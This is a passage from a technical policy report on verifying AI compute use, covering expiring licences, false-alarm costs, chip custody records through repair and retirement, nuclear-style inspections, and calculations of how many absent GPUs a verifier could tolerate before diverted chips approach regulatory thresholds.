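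The length of the licence determines how much computing an operator could do after breaking off contact. At the rate assumed earlier, 100,000 chips would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a 30-day licence period, ten times the EU threshold. Keeping the total below 10²⁵ FLOP would limit licences to about 69 hours. If the operator renewed them daily, each licence would always have at least 45 hours left, many times the length of an incident like the one in June 2025. An operator could therefore run reliably on short licences by renewing them well before they expire.

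A cluster could also pause after each membership change until the verifier acknowledged the new record. With 160 changes a day, an automatic acknowledgement that took one second would pause the cluster for less than three minutes a day. If a person had to approve each change and took five minutes, the cluster would be idle for more than half the day. Letting the cluster keep working while a few records awaited acknowledgement would reduce the delay but allow time for undeclared work.

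*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes tamper-proof limits on computation in its proposal for a global "pause button". It also suggests hardware that automatically shuts down clusters above a threshold. A limit on computation would still work if the chips lost contact with the verifier, but it would have to count each chip's work correctly across restarts and replacements. The paper acknowledges that the mechanisms that require new hardware are not ready for use.

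| Policy | Effect if the verifier is unreachable | What an operator gains by breaking contact |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold keys | Running jobs continue, but restarts may fail | Continued use of anything already decrypted |
| Expiring licences | Work continues until the licences expire | The rest of the licence period |
| Acknowledge each record | Work stops at the next membership change | The time until that change |
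| Compute limit | Work continues up to the limit | The unused part of the limit |
| Record only | Work continues | As much time as the verifier takes to react |

### What false alarms cost

Fail-closed policies are disruptive in a large synchronous job because one healthy chip that fails its check can stop all the others. If N chips each undergo one check a day and a healthy chip fails the check with probability p, the expected number of false stops per day is Np.

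For 16,384 chips and a probability of one in a million, this gives 0.016 stops a day, or one every two months. At one in 10,000, there would be 1.6 a day. The Llama 3 run already had 7.8 unexpected interruptions a day, so an extra 0.016 would hardly matter, but an extra 1.6 would add about a fifth. At ten minutes each, 1.6 stops would waste 1.1% of the day, not counting repeated work. Petrie and Aarne, who want false alarms to be rare, guess that developers would typically consider a cost increase of more than 1–2% a significant burden. A sudden halt can also have side effects, like the delay from power smoothing in Meta's test.

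Larger clusters and more frequent checks require a lower error rate. With 100,000 chips and hourly checks, even one false failure per million checks would stop the job 2.4 times a day. NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide lists causes of failure but not how often they occur. To show with 95% confidence that the false-failure rate was below one in a million, an operator would need about three million checks without a false failure. Checking each of 16,384 chips once a day, an operator would need six months to run that many.

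Retrying a failed check greatly reduces false stops if errors are independent. If a stop required two failures in a row, an error rate of one in 10,000 would become one in 100 million, or one false stop in about 17 years for 16,384 chips. But a second attempt during an outage or after a certificate has expired will fail for the same reason as the first, so these causes would account for most of the remaining false stops.

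The verifier can also avoid much of the disruption by giving the operator a short time to remove a chip that fails attestation. The chip may still be computing normally, so the operator could remove it after the next checkpoint without losing any work. With elastic training, the other replicas could then continue.

### Responding in stages

NVIDIA's advice to customers depends on the type of failure, according to the guide for its Python software. If the measurements don't match, the user should reset the GPU, reload the driver and check again, and stop using the device if the problem remains. If NVIDIA has revoked the GPU's certificate, the user should stop using the GPU and get a replacement.

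A verifier would need to change the order slightly, because a reset could erase altered software before anyone examined it. The operator should first send the failed report to the verifier. The full sequence could then be as follows:

1. **Retry.** The verifier sends a new nonce within minutes. This resolves brief network faults.
2. **Grace period.** If there is still no reply, the chip may continue working for a few hours while the operator investigates.
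3. **Exclusion.** The operator removes the server or replica from the job, and the other chips continue.
4. **Inquiry.** The verifier compares the operator's explanation with repair records and power readings, and may ask to inspect the chip.
5. **Halt.** The whole job stops. This should require strong evidence, such as two contradictory member lists signed by the operator, or a refusal to allow an inquiry.

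If a report shows the wrong measurements and a retry gives the same result, the grace period should not apply. A missing report should be allowed more time because it has more innocent causes, but it must eventually lead to the same outcome. Otherwise an operator with altered firmware would always withhold the report.

The grace period also needs a cumulative limit. If the only limit were 24 hours per absence, a chip could reply once a day and do undeclared work in between. Allowing a total of 24 hours of absence in any 30 days would cap undeclared work at about 3% of the chip's time. When the verifier's service fails, the lost time should not count against the operator, but the verifier should check the affected chips as soon as the service returns.

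An excluded chip may still work, so it has to stay on the list of hardware the operator must account for. Exclusion should also lead to an inquiry unless repair records explain it.

### A regular all-well signal

Under one proposal, each chip would regularly send a signed message directly to the verifier that all is well, and a missing message would trigger an investigation. If chips instead sent an alarm only when they detected tampering, an operator could suppress it by unplugging the chip. The heartbeats in the DARPA protocol work in a similar way, except that other devices in the swarm record them.

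Each message would need a nonce or a counter value to prevent replay. Like other attestation reports, it would not show which job the chip was running.

This proposal requires less of the hardware than an automatic shutdown does. Petrie and Aarne argue that a tamper-evident enclosure, which preserves signs of interference, is enough to verify past use. A guarantee about future use needs an enclosure that permanently disables the chip when someone attacks it. A false alarm would then destroy a working GPU, whereas a false alarm from a tamper-evident enclosure leads to an inspection.

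Inspectors should be able to manage the workload if software handles the routine cases. At the rate estimated in the previous section, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would lose about 25 servers a day to faulty GPUs and memory. A program could match most of these outages to repair records, leaving inspectors to pursue only those without a convincing explanation.

### Domestic rules and agreements between rivals

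Under domestic rules, it is usually better to record failed checks and investigate them later than to stop the work. A regulator can demand documents, enter the data centre and fine the company, so an operator gains little from a temporary gap in the evidence. While the regulator has these powers, it is hard to justify a fail-closed system, in which an outage of the regulator's servers could stop work across the whole industry. Petrie and Aarne suggest that trusted intermediaries such as cloud providers could verify how customers use their chips.

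The strongest argument for using automatic stops domestically is that some models might be dangerous as soon as training ends, so a fine would come too late. Al Ramiah and colleagues want to make such training runs technically infeasible as well as illegal. But a limit on total computation would address this risk more directly than a shutdown after every missed check.

Rival states lack most of these powers over each other. A record that reliably exposes missing chips may still be enough if the main worry is secret cheating, because the other side can respond by leaving the agreement. But detection alone would not slow down a state that openly abandoned the agreement and ran its chips at full speed. Expiring licences would, as long as the state could not bypass them.

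But whoever issues the licences can shut down the other side's clusters. A state is unlikely to give a rival this power, or to rely on an American company's certificates to run its own data centres. Petrie and Aarne therefore require a design that outsiders can audit for hidden means of surveillance or control. Requiring several states to approve each licence would prevent any one state from issuing licences alone, but if approval had to be unanimous, any one of them could stop everyone's work.

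A compromise would be to issue licences automatically as long as chips sent valid evidence, and to let an agreed majority of states block renewal only after an inquiry. This would limit both sides' opportunities for abuse, but each licence would have to last at least as long as an inquiry. If that were two weeks, 100,000 chips could perform almost 5×10²⁵ FLOP in that time. States that wanted a tighter limit would have to complete inquiries within days or let chips stop before the cause was known.

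## Design proposals for admitting, repairing and retiring chips

The verifier needs different information at each stage of a server's life. For example, a memory error might stop a server that holds eight of a cluster's 98,304 GPUs. A technician removes the server, a repairer replaces a part, and the server returns to service. The operator retires it two years later.

| Stage | What the verifier needs to know | Possible evidence |
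|---|---|---|
| Failure | When the eight GPUs last worked for the cluster | Last valid attestation reports |
| Removal | Where the server is, and that it is switched off | Cameras, seals, inspectors |
| Replacement | Which eight GPUs took over, and where they were before | Attestation reports, storage records |
| Repair | Who has the server and what they changed | Signed handovers, repair report |
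| Return | Whether the GPUs are the same ones and run approved firmware | New reports, counters, inspection of seals |
| Retirement | That the GPUs will not compute again | Witnessed destruction |

The proposals that bear on these stages mostly come from work on smuggling and treaties, so they need some adapting to routine maintenance.

### How a cluster admits its members

Petrie and Aarne propose to give each GPU a guarantee processor, a small chip with an openly published design that monitors how the GPU is used. In their most secure version, all data entering or leaving the GPU pass through this processor, which encrypts them. Two GPUs can then work together only if their guarantee processors have exchanged keys. Forming a cluster takes seven steps:

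1. The operator declares a graph of the cluster, which lists every device by its unique ID and specifies which devices may send data to which.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the graph and lists the devices it needs to send data to.
3. It obtains the public keys of those devices. It can request them from an outside authority, which returns the keys with a certificate of approval and can limit the bandwidth or duration. Alternatively, it can look them up in a table stored locally.
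4. It generates a random session key for encrypting its outgoing data.
5. It encrypts this session key with each recipient's public key and sends it to them.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key and can check that the sender has approval to communicate with them.
7. They load the key and can now read the sender's data.

The choice in step 3 matters most to a verifier. If an outside authority approves the connections, it learns the layout of the cluster before work starts and again at each replacement, but an outage at the authority would hold up every repair. A local table avoids this dependence, but the verifier would need another way to learn which chips joined, and the table would not include spares made after it was issued. The manufacturer would normally supply the table. For a treaty, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the chips' manufacture publish its own table,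 so that anyone can compare them.

### Replacing one server

Replacing a server repeats all seven steps, but only for the new GPUs and the devices they communicate with. Suppose each GPU exchanges data directly with 100 others, none of them in its own server. The eight new GPUs send their session keys to 800 partners, and the partners send theirs back. This takes 1,600 encryptions, compared with 9.8 million for forming the whole cluster.

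The partners should also replace their own session keys. In this design each GPU uses a single key for all its recipients, so the removed server holds the keys of 800 GPUs that are still in use. Petrie and Aarne warn that anyone who compromises one device could use such keys to read or forge other devices' messages, and a server on a repair bench is an easy target. If all 800 partners generate new keys and send them to their 100 recipients, the total rises to 80,800 encryptions. With 80 replacements a day, that averages about 66 encryptions a day per GPU in the cluster, which is a small load.

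A restart also requires new session keys. The proposed encryption method, AES-GCM, becomes insecure if a device uses the same key and nonce twice, which could happen if a power cut erases the device's record of which nonces it has used.

Some network switches sum the gradients that GPUs send each other. To sum encrypted gradients, they would need guarantee processors too, so replacing such a switch would also change the membership.

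O'Gara and colleagues ask how to update a fixed set of permitted chips, and this protocol is one possible answer. They also describe a looser alternative, in which each chip limits how many others it will connect to and only a trusted authority can raise the limit. Swapping eight GPUs for eight others leaves the number unchanged, so repairs would need no new permission. But a verifier could not learn from the limit which chips took part in a run or where the old ones went.

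### Mixing compliant and non-compliant chips

An operator could also use a replacement to bring in a noncompliant chip. Baker and colleagues consider a scheme in which chips sign certificates describing their work. An operator could build a cluster in which only some chips run the required software. The others could exchange data without logging it, or a noncompliant main processor could send a compliant GPU instructions that never appear in a log.

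Baker and colleagues suggest two remedies. In the first, each compliant chip requests a verifier-signed certificate from the others to show that they run the required software. In the second, the main processor tracks the chips in its cluster and includes their identities in the work certificate, so that the verifier can detect additions and omissions.

The first remedy can keep a bad chip out, while the second reveals it only afterwards and depends on the main processor, which may report falsely. Both are still worth having, because the first doesn't give the verifier a list. Neither helps if a chip passes the check and then restarts with different software. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest encrypting the connection or repeating the challenge from time to time. If the encrypted connection's session key is lost at a restart, the chip has to pass the check again.

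The check has to cover every part that handles data, including CPUs and network cards. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices could pass averaged gradients between two supposedly separate clusters. A single compromised replacement part could therefore connect a declared cluster to a hidden one.

### Sealed enclosures and repairs

A guarantee processor would be little use if the operator could bypass it, so Petrie and Aarne place it and the GPU in a secure enclosure. The enclosure could surround one chip, a circuit board, a server, a rack or even a data centre. Larger enclosures need less adapting to each type of chip and are probably quicker to deploy. But they are more likely to contain something that breaks, and ideally nobody would open an enclosure once it was closed.

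The type of enclosure determines how much it hinders repairs. With a tamper-evident enclosure, inspectors could watch a repair and then fit a new seal. An enclosure that disables the chip when someone breaks in, for example by discharging capacitors into its circuits, would presumably also disable it during an honest repair. A third type derives the chip's secret key from the enclosure's physical properties. Opening the enclosure changes those properties and destroys the key, so the chip might still work but could no longer sign as the same device.

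Petrie and Aarne propose avoiding the conflict by putting more chips inside the enclosure than the system needs, much as solid-state drives contain spare memory. This suits a rack in which all GPUs connect through central switches. It suits Google's TPUs less well because they are connected in a grid, where a failed chip disrupts the routes between the others.

Reflection AI's main job uses 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack, which leaves eight spares. At the Llama 3 run's rate of GPU processor and memory faults, 64 GPUs would have 5.8 such faults a year, and the spares would run out after about 16 months. At the lower rate of Meta's later 32,000-GPU job, they would last about four years. Both estimates assume that every fault ruins a GPU, which understates how long the spares would last, because a reset fixes many faults. They also leave out failures among the spares themselves, which would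 use them up sooner.

Spare GPUs don't help when a power supply or network card breaks, and such parts fail often. Designers could keep these parts outside the seal where possible. The verifier also has to list the spare GPUs as members, because a spare inside the seal is a working chip that could be running another job.

A tamper-evident enclosure with spares and supervised repairs seems the best compromise for a verifier who wants evidence of past use. It lets the operator postpone most repairs and do several in one visit.

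### When a repaired chip counts as new

NVIDIA fuses each GPU's identity key into the chip, so the GPU keeps its identity through most repairs.

| Change | Identity | What the verifier should do |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | Same | Request a new report |
| New firmware | Same device key, new attestation key | Compare the report with the new reference values |
| New fan or power supply | Same | Request a new report and check the seal |
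| New network card | Same GPU, new card | Record which card belongs to which GPU |
| Repair of the GPU's circuit board | Same, if the original chip remains | Inspect the GPU before readmitting it |
| New GPU | New | Start a new record and follow the old chip |

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card a promising place for a guarantee processor because other companies could add it to existing GPUs. But the guarantee processor's key would then belong to the card. Replacing the card would make an old GPU look new, and replacing the GPU behind the card might go unnoticed. The seal would have to hold the card and the GPU together, and the verifier would have to record the identities of both.

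If a repair destroys a GPU's key, the GPU needs a new one, and the record should link it to the old one. Otherwise the old identity will stay in the record as a chip that nobody can present, and the chip's history of past work will be lost. A repaired chip that keeps its identity should not automatically keep the same level of trust, because someone has had physical access to it.

Baker and colleagues propose a counter for detecting unapproved firmware. The verifier could compare the counter's values before and after a repair to check whether such firmware was used. Repairers may need special firmware for their tests, though, so either the manufacturer would have to sign it or the repairer would have to explain the resulting increase in the counter.

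Old firmware is another risk. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes firmware that occasionally records a fingerprint of the model in a chip's memory. Manufacturers have already signed versions without this feature, so a spare chip from a warehouse could arrive with firmware that is genuine but out of date. Shavit suggests preventing chips from reverting to older versions and having them attest to the update well before an inspection, so that an operator cannot install it at the last minute.

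### What a custody record should contain

Several proposals would track chips throughout their lives. Shavit describes a directory of chip owners that begins at the factory and is updated when a chip is resold or damaged. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) discusses a registry with mandatory reports of possession, transfer and decommissioning. It describes this as especially effective against training spread over many sites, because such training is less efficient and so needs more chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues would record serial numbers, owners, locations, declared uses and transfers, but warn that such a system could become merely symbolic without regular checks.

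These fields would help to find a smuggled chip. A custody record for a cluster under constant repair needs more detail:

- the serial number and a hash of the device's public key, since a dead chip may still have a legible number but cannot prove that it holds the key
- the chip's position in the cluster, the time of its last valid report and its last counter readings
- the fault code, and who diagnosed the fault
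- each location and custodian, with dates and the signatures of both parties at every handover
- the parts replaced, the seal numbers before and after, and the results of tests
- the date, place and witnesses of the chip's destruction

Having both parties sign for each handover makes it harder to invent a repair. If the operator records sending eight GPUs to a repairer on Monday and the repairer signs for seven on Wednesday, the verifier knows that one disappeared in transit and whom to ask about it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would make the latest holder in the chain responsible for a diverted chip, which gives every company a reason to count what it receives. It also argues that random audits of the register would probably be enough, because a data centre for frontier training needs so many chips.

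A custodian's signature is only as reliable as the custodian. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). A repairer that the operator owns or pays well might also sign whatever the operator asks it to.

Physical checks can support the signatures. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests joint monitoring of the entrances through which chips enter and leave a data centre, and rates this as highly feasible within two years. Cameras inside would be used to detect anyone removing, adding or modifying chips. Broken servers could be kept in a locked store under the same cameras. A draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial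 Superintelligence* (2025) requires that hardware be switched off if inspectors cannot adequately verify it, and that inspectors keep checking that it stays off.

Storing spares under seal would also help to clear those that a heartbeat protocol would treat as suspect. An unbroken seal and a complete record would be evidence that nobody had extracted a spare's keys during storage.

It is better to prevent chips from leaving a monitored system than to search for them later. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that prevention remains manageable even for fairly small facilities, whereas detecting hidden chips becomes intractable as facilities shrink.

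### Broken chips can work again

A chip that an operator writes off may have years of use left. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, describes about a dozen small companies in China that repair advanced NVIDIA GPUs, mostly H100s. The United States bans the export of these chips to China, and NVIDIA cannot legally repair them there. The companies diagnose faults in memory and circuit boards and replace broken parts. One charges $1,400 to $2,800 per GPU, and another charges about 10% of the original price.

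The first company repairs up to 500 AI chips a month and the second up to 200. At full capacity, the two could return 8,400 chips to service in a year. If all were H100s running at the rate assumed earlier, they could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about five weeks. A custody record should therefore not end with "beyond repair by the manufacturer".

The first company also has a room for 256 servers, where it tests its repairs by imitating customers' data centres. At eight GPUs per server, the room would hold 2,048 GPUs. A verifier should therefore treat a large repair site as a possible cluster and apply the same rules to it.

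Outside China, NVIDIA usually replaces a GPU that proves defective under warranty, which normally lasts three years. For the verifier, a typical warranty claim therefore means that an old chip leaves and a new one joins, even if the operator calls it a repair. If the manufacturer later refurbished the old chip and sold it to someone else, its identity would reappear in another cluster. Verifiers could explain this if they shared a registry, but not if they kept separate records for each cluster.

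### Revoking a chip's credentials

Verifiers should stop accepting a retired chip's key, even if the chip still works. A verifier can keep its own list of retired identities and reject any report from them, without waiting for NVIDIA to revoke the chips' certificates. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol, the outside authority would refuse to release these chips' public keys. Clusters that use local tables would need updated ones, since an old table would still admit a retired chip.

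A temporary hold would keep a chip that is only away for repair out of the cluster until the verifier accepted its return. Permanent revocation would be too drastic in that case, but it should be used if there are signs that someone extracted the chip's key, even if the hardware works perfectly.

Putting expiry dates on the certificates that chips show one another would handle many cases automatically. If certificates lasted a week, a server that spent three weeks in repair would need new ones to rejoin. The other chips would not need to receive a revocation message, which helps in a cluster without an internet connection. But the verifier would have to renew the certificates of 98,304 GPUs every week.

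Revoking the certificate of a supposedly destroyed chip reveals a mistake or a lie if the chip later tries to attest, but the chip can still compute in a cluster where nobody asks for its certificate. Preventing it from working at all would require expiring licences or physical destruction.

### Laws on where chips are

The US Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, and *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, listed it among three bills planned for the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that on 3 December the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills, presumably the same ones. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will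 probably become law.

The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a way of checking whether exported chips have been illegally diverted. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) says the department could choose from several methods, including signals that reveal a chip's location and periodic on-site audits or inventories. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a company could move incriminating hardware before the inspectors arrived. Checks of a repair store would have the same weakness, because an operator who knew the date could borrow chips to replace any that were missing.

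The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA did not put this in writing or respond to requests for comment.

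Location signals would help a verifier track working spares but not broken chips, because a failed GPU cannot reply and one on a test bench may reply from the wrong location. The signals are also imprecise. A server at a known location measures how long a chip takes to reply, and since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. That may be enough to identify the country, but not to tell whether the chip is in the cluster or in the building next door. Ansari cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for such a system, so it could be a cheap addition to audits. For failed hardware, on-site inventories are the more useful of the act's options.

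### What nuclear inspection offers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the usual model for AI treaties, verifies that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Ansari compares a chip registry to nuclear material accountancy, in which inspectors check the material present against the declared amounts.

The equivalent for chips would be a simple balance. Suppose a site starts the month with 102,000 GPUs, receives 1,500, sends 1,100 away for repair and destroys 300. It should then have 102,100. If inspectors count 102,060, the operator has to explain 40 missing chips. Chips are easier to account for than uranium in one respect, because they come in whole units with serial numbers. But large clusters change every day, so the inspectors need a record that is accurate to the hour of their count.

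The IAEA also uses seals and cameras, increasingly with round-the-clock surveillance, as the draft treaty notes. These do not have to be perfect. Petrie and Aarne say some Cold War seals could apparently be broken, but think it would be hard to tamper with a large share of a data centre's chips unnoticed. Ansari likewise argues for hardware that reveals tampering, on the IAEA's model, rather than tamper-proof hardware.

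A verifier must also plan for seals and cameras that fail. If the camera in the repair store stops for a weekend, nobody can recover the missing footage, but inspectors can count the stock again. They can read every serial number, request a signed report from every chip that still works, examine the seals, and compare the chips' usage counters with their last recorded values. A complete count would show where the chips are now, but only the counters could reveal whether someone used them over the weekend. If a chip has no such counter, no later inspection could determine whether it was used during that time.

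Baker and colleagues describe two other nuclear practices that would suit repairs. Inspectors check a facility's design, including during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms. A hidden room next to a repair store would be an obvious place to keep working chips that had been reported as broken. A refusal to cooperate can also count as a sign of a violation, so an operator could not avoid questions about a missing server by keeping inspectors out.

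### Cost, secrecy and dead chips

Operators may object to the cost of these measures. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would accept a cost increase of up to 5% if regulations required it, and up to 20% with strong support from the leadership. Inspectors would account for only a small part of that. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs that lost 25 servers a day to faulty GPUs and memory would have about 9,100 faulty GPUs a year. Checking them all would take nine inspectors, and checking a random tenth would take one. By comparison, the GPUs themselves would cost $3 billion at the price of $30,000 each that Baker and colleagues use.

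Delays would cost more. If all 25 servers had to wait an extra day for an inspector, 200 GPUs would always be idle, or 0.2% of the cluster. A five-day wait would leave 1% idle. It would be better to let the replacement start work immediately and inspect the broken server later, while it is in the locked store.

Secrecy is a more serious concern, especially between rival states. Inspectors might see confidential equipment, and a failed server may have valuable data on its drives. Shavit suggests removing the storage and taking the chips to a neutral site, so that inspectors need not enter the data centre. If they do enter, the operator's staff can accompany them, as happens in nuclear inspections. Custody records could also reveal where a company keeps its hardware and how reliable that hardware is. The operator could give the verifier hashes of the records and disclose full entries only for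 the chips selected for inspection.

NVIDIA has also objected to backdoors, kill switches and spyware in its chips. In reply, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes an earlier version of the bill, which did not require any mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions. A custody record shouldn't raise this problem, since it doesn't require a way to switch off a chip remotely.

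The hardest objection is that a dead chip cannot attest. Its last report shows only that it was working at that time. Some broken GPUs can still sign, for example if only part of their memory has failed, and the operator should collect a final report from these before removing them. For GPUs that cannot sign, inspectors have to rely on the physical serial number. Shavit notes that manufacturers often burn this number into the chip, where it can be read both electronically and by eye.

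A dishonest operator could try to copy the number onto a scrap chip, hand over the scrap chip for destruction and keep the real chip. To make this risky, the manufacturer or an independent laboratory could take apart a random sample of dead chips before destruction and look for the claimed fault. A chip with no fault, or of the wrong model, would be strong evidence of cheating. Fire or severe damage will still leave a few chips that nobody can identify. Shavit proposes tolerating isolated losses but investigating if many of one owner's chips are lost or destroyed beyond recognition.

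## Calculations of how many members may be missing

Custody records and inspections can show where a particular chip went, but a verifier also has to decide how many chips may be absent before it starts an inquiry. The answer depends mostly on how often servers leave the cluster and how long they stay away. The calculations below are original, apart from those credited to a source, and rest on these assumptions:

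- The cluster has 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers of eight.
- One server leaves for every 50,000 GPU-hours of operation. This was the rate of unexpected interruptions in the Llama 3 run. Some interruptions remove no hardware, so it may overstate removals.
- Repairs take one day on average. This is a guess, given how little operators have published about repair times.
- Servers fail independently and at a constant rate.
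- Each GPU performs 4×10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, which is 40% of a peak of 10¹⁵. Kokolis and colleagues quote a utilisation of 38–43% for Llama 3.

A chip counts as absent only if it returns no valid attestation report. Counting every chip outside the training job would give a much larger number. In Meta's elastic training test, one failed GPU took 8,192 GPUs out of training for about 10 minutes. With two failures an hour, about 2,700 GPUs would be out of the job on average, but nearly all of them would still work and could attest. In Lablup's cluster, operators kept suspect servers out of the main job by giving them small jobs. The server they excluded most often ran such a job the whole time it was excluded.

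### The average and the margin

The average number of absent servers is the number of servers removed per day multiplied by the average repair time in days. At one removal per 50,000 GPU-hours, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has two removals an hour, or 48 a day. If repairs take one day on average, an average of 48 servers are absent, or 384 GPUs at eight per server.

The actual number of missing servers varies by chance. If failures are independent, the standard deviation is the square root of the average, here about 6.9 servers. Three standard deviations above the average is about 69 servers, or 550 GPUs.

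| Case | Average absent | Three standard deviations above |
|---|---|---|
| One-day repairs | 48 servers, 384 GPUs (0.4%) | 69 servers, 550 GPUs (0.55%) |
| Week-long repairs | 336 servers, 2,688 GPUs (2.7%) | 391 servers, 3,130 GPUs (3.1%) |
| One-day repairs, but each failure removes a 72-GPU rack | 48 racks, 3,456 GPUs (3.5%) | 69 racks, 4,950 GPUs (5.0%) |

The repair time matters far more than the margin for chance. An operator that repaired servers in a day but persuaded the verifier that repairs took a week could have about 2,300 more GPUs missing than its repairs accounted for.

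An average can also hide the difference between quick and slow repairs. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) simulates a cluster in which automated repairs take two hours and manual ones take two days. These values are hypothetical and do not describe Meta's clusters, although two of the researchers work at Meta. If every removed server first spends two hours in automated repair and a fifth then need manual repair, the average number absent falls to 23 servers, about 19 of which are in manual repair. The minority of servers that need manual repair would therefore account for most of the absences a verifier sees at any moment.

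### Comparing the result with estimates of spare servers

Operators need roughly as many spare servers as they have servers away for repair, so estimates of spares are a useful check. Epoch AI calculates that a cluster of a million GPUs, with 20 failures an hour and one-day replacements, needs 480 spare servers, the same 0.4% share as above. But 480 is the average number absent, so the spares would run out almost half the time. A margin of three standard deviations would raise the number to 546. Epoch AI also writes that the cost stays below 1% even if replacements take several days. But at the failure rate it assumes, more than 1% of servers would be absent if replacements took longer than 2.6 days.

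The margin shrinks relative to the average number of absent servers as a cluster grows. It adds 14% to the average for a million GPUs but 43% for 100,000. A cluster of 1,000 GPUs would average half an absent server and need an allowance of three, or 2.4% of its GPUs. A single percentage for all cluster sizes would be too strict for small clusters or too loose for large ones.

Pattabiraman and colleagues conclude that a job on 4,096 servers needs at most 32 additional servers. But they also give the total as 4,160, which is 64 more than the job needs, so the additional servers amount to between 0.8% and 1.6% of the job's size. Their simulated servers fail more than twice as often as those in the Llama 3 run, which explains part of the difference from Epoch AI's figure.

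*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) gives a much higher estimate. It is a study of Delta, a cluster of 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois, and it projects that large jobs would need 5–20% extra GPUs. The 20% figure comes from a simulated job on 800 GPUs with 40-minute recoveries and a 1% chance per hour that a GPU fails. Even if that chance applies to each GPU separately, only about five would be absent on average. The other 155 extra GPUs must compensate for something else, probably the time the whole job loses at each failure, so a verifier should not use the 20% figure as its allowance for absent GPUs.

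Delta's measured availability is more useful. Its servers went 67 hours between errors on average and took 0.3 hours to return to service, so they were unavailable about 0.5% of the time. That is close to the 0.4% calculated here, but Delta's absences were over 90 times as frequent and lasted about an eightieth as long. A count of missing chips would look almost the same in both clusters, although one mostly reboots servers and the other repairs them. (One of Delta's recoveries took 23 hours, because operators let other jobs on the server finish before they rebooted it.)

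### When many chips leave together

Losing a 72-GPU rack is equivalent to losing nine servers at once. If 384 GPUs are already absent, which is the average, losing one rack would raise the total to 456, still below the limit of 550. Losing three would raise it to 600, above the limit. Reflection AI has had several racks fail together, so an honest operator could exceed the limit within an afternoon.

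The number of missing GPUs varies more when they go missing in larger groups, even if the average stays at 384. When single servers go missing, the standard deviation is 55 GPUs. If whole racks went missing instead, an average of 5.3 racks would be missing, with a standard deviation of 2.3 racks, or 166 GPUs. The limit on missing GPUs would then have to rise from 550 to about 880.

The software that assigns work can also remove many working chips from a job because of one fault. According to *Morphlux* (2025), when a job spans several racks of Google's TPU chips, Google moves it off any rack with a failed chip. The working chips in that rack leave the job but should continue to attest.

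ByteDance already uses a statistical limit of this kind to decide how many spare machines to keep ready. Wan and colleagues estimate each machine's daily chance of failure and model the number of simultaneous failures with a binomial distribution, which assumes that machines fail independently. They keep enough spares to cover 99% of cases, which means two for a job on 128 or 256 machines, three for 512 and four for 1,024. All four figures fit only if about 1.2 of every 1,000 machines fail each day, a third of the rate assumed here.

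The same researchers treat switch failures separately, because one failed switch can remove 32 machines at once. Under the binomial model, the chance of that many simultaneous failures would be about one in 10³³. In their tests, they gave such events a weight of 1%. A verifier should likewise have a separate rule for large simultaneous losses.

ByteDance's 99% would also be too low for a verifier that counts absences every day, because the verifier could expect nearly one false alarm per 90-day run. An operator that runs out of spares only has to wait while more machines start up, but a verifier would have to open an inquiry.

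Assuming that faults are independent can also mislead an operator about how many spares it needs. Lablup had three spare servers for a job on 60. If servers failed independently at the rate in its records and repairs took one day, it would have run short on fewer than one day in 3,000. In practice, the spares were often unavailable because operators had set suspect servers aside. Another time, Lablup replaced hardware but did not renew the GPU licences, so the repaired servers could not rejoin and the job failed to restart for hours.

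### What an allowance could hide

Suppose a verifier accepts 1% of the cluster as absent without asking why. An operator could then divert 1,000 GPUs for a 90-day run:

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3×10²⁴ FLOP

This is about a third of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. An allowance of about 3.2% would reach the threshold, so the 3.1% limit for week-long repairs in the table above would let an operator hide almost enough compute for a regulated training run.

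These figures are upper limits because they assume that the diverted chips can work together at normal efficiency and that none of the operator's chips has failed. If 384 GPUs are absent for legitimate reasons, a 1% allowance would let the operator divert 616 others, which could perform 1.9×10²⁴ FLOP.

Allowances also add up across clusters. Shavit points out that several owners could each contribute a small share of their chips to one secret run, and suggests that an international verifier treat all of them as one large owner. If four clusters of 100,000 GPUs each had a 1% allowance, the missing chips could together perform more than 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, provided the owners could connect them. A 1% allowance would also be enough in a single cluster of 320,000 GPUs, because the allowance grows with the cluster while the threshold stays fixed.

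The quorum bounds for lying members don't show how many GPUs can safely be missing. They tolerate just under a third of members, and a third of 100,000 GPUs could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

### Four rules for accepting absences

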